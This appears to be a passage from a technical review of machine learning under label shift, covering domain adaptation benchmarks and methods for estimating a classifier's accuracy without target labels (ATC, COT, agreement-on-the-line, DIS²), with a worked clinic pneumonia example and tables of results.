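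On these pairs they compared 13 domain adaptation methods, training more than 30,000 models. Some methods align representations, and others use self-training, in which a model labels the target inputs and then trains on those labels. A third group adjusts only a few parameters of a trained model to suit the target. The researchers chose settings by accuracy on held-out source data, since a real user would have no target labels.

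They also tested a correction that works with almost any of these methods:

1. Before each epoch, draw a source sample with equal numbers from every class. Use the current classifier to label the target inputs, and draw equal numbers from each predicted class. Then run one epoch of the adaptation method on the balanced data.
2. After training, estimate the target's class frequencies with a label shift estimator, by default RLLS. Multiply the classifier's probabilities by those frequencies and rescale.

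Balancing removes the mismatch in label frequencies that makes alignment fail, so the adaptation method can handle changes in appearance. Reweighting then restores the target's frequencies. If the clinic balanced its August records, a coughing patient would have an 89% chance of pneumonia. Reweighting by the actual frequencies, 30% with pneumonia and 70% without, brings this to 77%, the same answer as before. With real data, both steps are approximate, because the balancing relies on predicted labels and the estimator relies on an assumption that the benchmark is designed to violate.

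Without the correction, most methods beat an unadapted classifier when class frequencies changed little, but did worse than it under the most severe shifts. On images, the exception was Noisy Student, a form of self-training. Methods designed for relaxed label shift also did worse than the unadapted classifier under severe shifts. With the correction, accuracy often rose by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts, and changed by less than half a point when class frequencies did not shift. Reweighting slightly hurt some methods when the shift was small.

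The best method depended on the type of data. FixMatch, another form of self-training, with both corrections did best on images, and a version of domain-adversarial training did best on tables. On text, the unadapted classifier with reweighting alone did best overall. In detecting toxic comments, for example, reweighting raised the unadapted classifier from 86.8% to 89.1%, while no adaptation method exceeded 87.4% without correction. This result favors the label shift estimators over more elaborate adaptation, at least where the language within each class changes little.

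The choice of when to stop training mattered about as much as the correction. Stopping at the best target accuracy instead of the best source accuracy changed the results by about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data. A researcher who uses target labels to decide when to stop can therefore report a gain that users without those labels could not reproduce. Batch size had a similar effect in one comparison. Using the original batch size of SENTRY, one of the specialized methods, reproduced its published results but also improved FixMatch significantly.

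### How far the benchmark results carry

The main limit is that Garg and colleagues simulated the class frequencies, drawing them at random and independently of how the inputs had changed. In an epidemic, a new variant may alter both the number of cases and their symptoms. They also used networks that are now old, such as ResNet-50 and DistilBERT, and left to future work the methods that first learn representations from unlabeled source and target data together. Newer networks will not remove the failure of alignment methods when class frequencies change, because that failure has been proved. The broader finding that adaptation methods fail under such changes, the ranking of methods and the size of the gains rest on experiments alone.

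Garg and colleagues found that the estimators' success depended on how the class-conditional distributions had changed, and they described explaining this mathematically as an important open task. The two-class calculation for the clinic bounds the damage only if someone knows how much the flag rates have changed, which no one can learn from unlabeled data.

Several later studies, including Zhang and colleagues' work on LEIP, still assume fixed class-conditional distributions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows what depends on that assumption for prediction sets that must include the true label 90% of the time within every class. Under pure label shift, source examples of a class can calibrate the sets for target examples of the same class, and this kept coverage near 90% in simulations with 10 and 60 classes. The paper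 describes pure label shift as the boundary of an impossibility result for such guarantees. The street images that Li and colleagues tested appear to lie beyond that boundary.

### New classes and frequencies that keep changing

Ordinary label shift does not allow for a disease that was absent from the source. In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) let one new class appear in the target while the old classes keep their class-conditional distributions. Without further assumptions, prevalence in the clinic can't be identified, because a new disease could account for any number of the coughs. It can be identified if, for example, each old class produces some inputs that no other class, old or new, ever produces. Their method, PULSE, estimates the relative frequencies of the old classes from the inputs that the source classifier assigns most confidently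 to each class. It reweights the source to match, treats the target as a mixture of this reweighted source and the new class, and trains a second classifier to separate the two. On CIFAR-10, PULSE reached 86% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best general-purpose method for new classes and 67% for the unadapted classifier. On photographs of skin diseases it reached 49%, up from 41% without adaptation. The comparison favors PULSE somewhat, because the researchers simulated shifts that satisfied its assumptions and ran the other methods with default settings.

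Frequencies may also change continually instead of once. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, apply BBSE's equation to each new input. The resulting estimates are right on average but very noisy. In the clinic, one coughing patient would imply a prevalence of 129%, and one without a cough −14%. Averaging over a long period reduces the noise but makes the estimate out of date. They therefore use an algorithm that in effect adjusts the period to the pace of change, and reweight the classifier's outputs with the resulting estimate. Over T rounds, the method's total extra loss compared with knowing the true frequencies grows roughly as T^(2/3) V^(1/3), where V is the total change in the frequencies. They prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. On CIFAR-10 with frequencies that jumped at random, their method cut the error rate from 16% to 10%.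 The best earlier method reached 11%, and using the true frequencies would have given 5.4%. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, update a probability distribution over the class frequencies after each input. They report estimates up to 12% closer to the truth than those of earlier methods, measured by a standard divergence, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have many more classes. Park, Joe and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, update the model itself, in larger steps when its predictions change more. Their method outperformed five earlier ones, but they did not compare it with the 2023 method. Both 2025 studies simulated the changing frequencies and kept the class-conditional distributions fixed.

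## Predicting accuracy without labels from deployment

A clinic that distrusts every correction may prefer to leave its classifier unchanged and find out how often it is now wrong. In August, 8% of patients coughed and had pneumonia, and 81% had neither a cough nor pneumonia. If a flag counts as a prediction of pneumonia, the cough classifier was therefore correct for 89% of patients. In January, 31% of patients cough, and the clinic wants to know the new accuracy without testing anyone for pneumonia.

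Under label shift, reweighting August's mistakes can predict the new accuracy. Missed cases made up 2% of patients and have an importance weight of 3, so they rise to 6%. False alarms made up 9% and have a weight of 0.78, so they drop to 7%, and accuracy falls to 87%. Under covariate shift, the weights depend on the symptom instead. Each coughing patient counts 31/17 times and every other patient 69/83 times, so false alarms rise to 16.4%, missed cases drop to 1.7%, and accuracy falls to 82%.

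*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, including Lipton, 2022) proves that this ambiguity is general. Even someone who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly can identify an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if further assumptions determine q(y|x), the target's version of p(y|x).

One half of the proof is immediate, because anyone who knows q(y|x) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. For the other half, if two versions of q(y|x) fit the data, we can construct a classifier that, wherever they disagree, predicts a class to which the first version assigns a lower probability than the second does. This classifier makes more mistakes if the first version is true. In the clinic, pneumonia is more probable under label shift than under covariate shift, both for patients who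 cough (77% against 47%) and for those who do not (9% against 2.4%). The classifier in the proof would therefore classify everyone as healthy, and its accuracy would be 70% under label shift and 84% under covariate shift.

It follows that predicting accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best classifier for the target, which also requires q(y|x), and that no method works for every kind of shift. But the theorem is about arbitrary classifiers, and the accuracy of a particular one may be easier to determine. With two classes, for example, a classifier that tosses a coin is right half the time whatever the shift. Methods that exploit regularities in how trained networks behave may therefore still work for some shifts.

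### Average Thresholded Confidence

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues propose, starts from a score that is high when the classifier is confident. They use two scores. Maximum confidence is the probability of the most probable class, max_y f_y(x). Negative entropy, Σ f_y(x) log f_y(x), also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. ATC then has two steps:

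1. On labeled source data held out from training, choose a threshold t so that the share of inputs scoring above t equals the classifier's accuracy.
2. Predict that the target accuracy is the share of target inputs scoring above t.

The cough classifier is too coarse for this. It has only two levels of confidence, so no threshold has 89% of August's patients above it. Suppose instead that a classifier's confidence varies from patient to patient, and that it classifies eight of ten validation patients correctly.

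| | Maximum confidence | Share above 0.63 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | .99, .97, .95, .90, .85, .80, .70, .65, .60, .55 | 80% | 80% |
| Target | .98, .93, .88, .75, .70, .62, .60, .58, .55, .52 | 50% | 71% |

Any threshold between .60 and .65 leaves eight source patients above it. With a threshold of .63, ATC predicts a target accuracy of 50%, while averaging the confidences gives 71%. The two differ because ATC uses confidence only to rank patients, without assuming the stated probabilities are accurate. Ten patients are too few in practice, because a threshold of .61 would fit the source equally well but predict 60%.

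ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even if it misjudges individual patients. Suppose that the classifier's two mistakes on the source were on the patients at .85 and .55. ATC then wrongly counts the patient at .85 as a correct prediction and the one at .60 as a mistake, but the two errors cancel. The threshold is chosen so that such errors cancel on the source, and the estimate for the target is correct if they cancel there too.

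### The experiments of 2022

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with four other methods:

- average confidence;
- difference of confidences, which subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy;
- reweighting, which groups source inputs by confidence and weights the groups to match the target;
- model disagreement, which trains two networks separately and takes the rate at which they disagree as the error rate.

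They tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on CIFAR and MNIST. The shifts included 19 kinds of image corruption at five intensities, newly collected test sets, sketches, satellite photographs from later years, and product reviews by new reviewers. In another set of tests, BREEDS, the classes stay the same but their members change, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, after recalibration on source data.

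| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Reweighting | Disagreement | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.50 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 10.12 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| Satellite photographs | 12.84 | 4.45 | 4.31 | 5.74 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
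| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 17.17 | 16.63 | 10.24 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 31.53 | 29.56 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

ATC is the most accurate method in every row, but its average error ranges from less than 1 point to more than 18. An 18-point error is too large for deciding whether to keep using a classifier. Recalibration usually reduced the error, but on corrupted ImageNet images it raised the error of the negative entropy version from 2.61 to 4.89.

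ATC still outperformed rival methods that were given labeled examples of other shifts. On Living-17, another BREEDS dataset, Garg and colleagues used labeled shifts within familiar subpopulations to fit a line predicting true accuracy from difference of confidences. This reduced that method's error on unseen subpopulations from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC's error was 10.2 without those labels.

### Why ATC can work, and how it fails

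Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is consistent in a simple model with two features. One feature always separates the classes, and the other is spurious, meaning it is correlated with the label but does not determine it. The shift changes only the strength of that correlation.

A hypothetical version with X-rays shows why the method works there. The reliable feature is a measure of shadow on the lungs, spread evenly from 1 to 11 among pneumonia patients and from −11 to −1 among the others. The spurious feature is the type of scanner, which correlates with pneumonia because staff tend to use a portable one for the sickest patients. The classifier adds 3 to the shadow measure for a portable scanner and subtracts 3 for a fixed one. It predicts pneumonia if the total is positive, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero.

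For 90% of source patients, the scanner indicates the correct diagnosis, and the classifier is always right because their totals are at least 4 away from zero. For the other 10%, the scanner is misleading. A pneumonia patient in this group has a total of the shadow minus 3, so the classifier is wrong when the shadow is between 1 and 3. This happens for a fifth of the group, and healthy patients mirror this, so the overall error rate is 2%. ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 1 from zero, because patients with shadows between 2 and 4 also make up a fifth of the group, so the share below the threshold matches the error rate. At a new hospital where the scanner is misleading for half of all patients, both the error rate and the share below the threshold rise to 10%. ATC's estimate is exactly right because both quantities grow in proportion to the misled group.

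The theorem also bounds the error from using a finite validation set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within √(log(8/δ)/(nc)) of the true value, where n is the number of validation examples and, for a classifier like this one, c is the share of source examples with a misleading spurious feature. With 10,000 validation examples and c = 0.1, the bound is about 7 percentage points at 95% probability.

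ATC can fail if the reliable feature changes too. Suppose the new hospital's cases are milder, with shadows only from 1 to 3.5, and the healthy patients' range narrows in the same way. The classifier now misclassifies 80% of the misled patients, but only 60% of the misled patients fall below the threshold. If they are again half of all patients, true accuracy is 60% and ATC predicts 70%. The narrower range removed half of the hesitant but correct predictions (shadows between 3 and 4) and none of the confident mistakes (shadows between 1 and 2), so the two groups no longer cancel out.

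### Strong results with a narrow guarantee

Within the two-feature model, ATC meets Lipton's standard for a principled method because the assumption is explicit, the accuracy is identifiable, and the error has a bound. None of this carries over to ImageNet, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. They write that the two-feature model is not meant to capture real images, that ATC must fail on some shifts, and that its error on unseen subpopulations is still large. They also point out that the two-feature model cannot explain why recalibration helps. With two classes, the usual recalibration leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged and so has no effect on ATC.

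They suggest a more general condition: confident mistakes and hesitant correct predictions should be equally common in the target. The predicted accuracy minus the true accuracy is exactly the share of confident mistakes minus the share of hesitant correct predictions, so the condition only restates that the predicted accuracy is correct. A doctor can defend the label shift assumption on causal grounds, but it is hard to see what medical knowledge could support the claim that these two shares will stay equal.

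ATC therefore falls short of the standard for guiding deployment, and the case for it rests on the kind of benchmark evidence that Lipton has criticized. The paper does go beyond that evidence by proving that ATC, like every rival method, depends on an assumption. A clinic willing to assume label shift doesn't need ATC, because it can reweight its mistakes from August and get an estimate with a guarantee.

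### Later estimators

In *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023), Maaz, Qiao and colleagues at Amazon prove that ATC's estimate depends only on how the chosen score ranks the inputs. With two classes, maximum confidence, negative entropy and several other common scores rank inputs identically, so they give the same estimate. The rankings can differ with three classes. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) have the same maximum, but negative entropy ranks the first as more confident.

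Maaz and colleagues then tested six scores on three text datasets and recommended maximum confidence, which is the fastest to compute and differed little from the others. They used each dataset's ordinary test split, so the results provide little evidence about shift. Even on these splits, the average error was around 10 points in many of the tests on Banking77, a collection of customer queries with up to 77 classes. They concluded that it is "still unclear why it seems to work so well".

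ATC's most troublesome errors are overestimates of accuracy. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, trace such errors to classifiers that predict some classes too often. Suppose half the animals in ten photographs are dogs, as in the source data, but a classifier labels nine as cats and one as a dog, all with full confidence. At least four predictions must be wrong, although average confidence puts accuracy at 100%. Their method, COT, turns the classifier's probabilities into labels with the source's class frequencies while moving as little probability as possible, and takes the average amount moved per example as the estimated error rate. A variant, COTT, applies an ATC-style threshold to the amounts moved for individual examples.

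In the COTT paper's tests on unseen subpopulations in Nonliving-26, COTT's accuracy estimates were off by 10.5 points and ATC's by 16.6. For some of those shifts, ATC predicted an error rate of about 10% when the classifier was wrong almost every time. But COT and COTT assume that class frequencies stay the same, and under label shift they change. On a dataset of toxic comments whose class frequencies do change, COTT's estimates were off by 4.7 points and ATC's by 2.3. In the clinic, if the classifier gave its yes-or-no answers with full confidence, COT would count the difference between the 31% flagged and August's 10% prevalence as mistakes and predict 79% accuracy. The true accuracy under label shift is 87%.

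Another approach compares many networks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, built on an earlier finding that, for many shifts, the source and target accuracies of different networks fall on a line:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. They found that the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. Agreement requires no labels, so a developer can estimate a and b from it and then convert each network's source accuracy into a target accuracy. For a network with 60% source accuracy on satellite photographs, the agreement line gives 55%, and the line fitted to true accuracies gives 53%.

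Unlike ATC, the method also gives users a warning sign, because when the agreement rates do not fall on a line, the accuracies generally do not either. This happened with tumor slides from different hospitals, where a line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. Where the pattern held, the estimates were within about 2 points of the true accuracy on average. Baek and colleagues observed the pattern only in neural networks and had no explanation for it.

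Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, argue that anyone who relies on an estimator because of its past results is implicitly assuming that the unknown condition behind its success will hold again. They aim for an upper bound on the error rate instead of a best guess. Their method, DIS², trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. The bound is

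target error ≤ source error + (target disagreement − source disagreement) + sampling term.

For example, if the source error is 10% and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, the target error is at most 38% plus the sampling term. This bound assumes that the classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic. The critic is a linear function of the network's features or outputs, so this amounts to assuming that the true labels increase disagreement no more than the worst such function would.

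Rosenfeld and Garg tested the methods on 11 image datasets. The table covers networks trained without domain-adversarial methods. A prediction is "safe" if the true error does not exceed it.

| Method | Average gap, in points | Safe predictions | Average overestimate of accuracy, when too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
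| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| DIS², using the network's outputs | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 |
| The same without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

ATC has the smallest average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, but it overestimates accuracy for 70% of the shifts. DIS² almost never overestimates, but its bound is much looser. With only 68 target images, as in some of the tests, the sampling term alone adds at least 18 points to the error bound.

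Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound being valid, much as ATC's condition is equivalent to ATC being accurate. Their assumption is more useful because it helps to predict when the bound will fail. For example, domain-adversarial training aligns source and target features, which also prevents the critic from finding much disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore expected the bound to be less reliable for networks trained this way, and the share of safe predictions fell from 99% to 75%. *ODD* (2025) builds on these experiments and proposes an estimator that accounts for the overlap between source and target.

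### Evaluations since 2025

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 label-free measures, including ATC and COT. ATC did well on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted ImageNet images, but less well for some networks on bird species and on images with three-dimensional changes. Measures that combined confidence with the spread of predictions across classes generally did best. The best measure was the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities. It is large when predictions are both confident and varied.

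The comparison measured how closely each score tracked true accuracy across test sets, which a score can do without being an estimate of accuracy. ATC gives a percentage directly, but converting the nuclear norm into one takes labeled examples of other shifts. Deng and colleagues also found that combined measures remained reliable when classes were moderately unbalanced but might not when the imbalance was severe, so a large label shift could make these measures unreliable too.

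ATC is no longer the most accurate method, but it is a baseline that takes little compute. It needs one network and a labeled validation set, and unlike COT, it does not require class frequencies to stay constant. It therefore gives a reasonable first estimate for corrupted images or newly collected data of a familiar kind. COTT has done better on unseen subpopulations, and DIS² is safer when overestimating accuracy would have serious consequences.

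Two papers from 2026 use information beyond the classifier's own outputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that shift amplifies the biases in those outputs. Its method, FRAP, combines the classifier's predictions with those of a general-purpose model trained on broad data, then measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination. The paper reports substantial improvements over earlier estimators. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on labeled tests of many models so that it can adapt to a new architecture. The impossibility result still applies to both methods. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most performance estimation research makes strong assumptions about where the shift originates, and studies cases in which the population and the quality of the data change together.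 *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that guarantees for domain adaptation require some control over how source and target labels are related, and that the usual measure of this relationship cannot in general be estimated without target labels.

For language models, the most direct evidence favors agreement over confidence. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied fine-tuned versions of models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Copies fine-tuned from the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree too often on target data, which makes the agreement line wrong. Starting each copy's final layer from different random values largely solved this. On questions about Reddit posts, the predictions had an average relative error of 3.5%, compared with 9.6% when the copies differed only in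 the order of their training data. The agreement method was the only one tested that was accurate on every task, and it can predict measures other than accuracy, which confidence methods often cannot.

More recent studies have tested language models' confidence, but not ATC itself. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models to state how sure they were of their answers. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence. ATC could still work with poorly calibrated scores because it needs only a ranking, but if a model gave 95% confidence for most of its answers, a threshold could barely separate them. Repeated sampling may give a finer score. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that how often a model repeats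 its own answer tracks correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets. To use that score in ATC, a developer would still have to assume that a threshold set on one kind of question holds for another.
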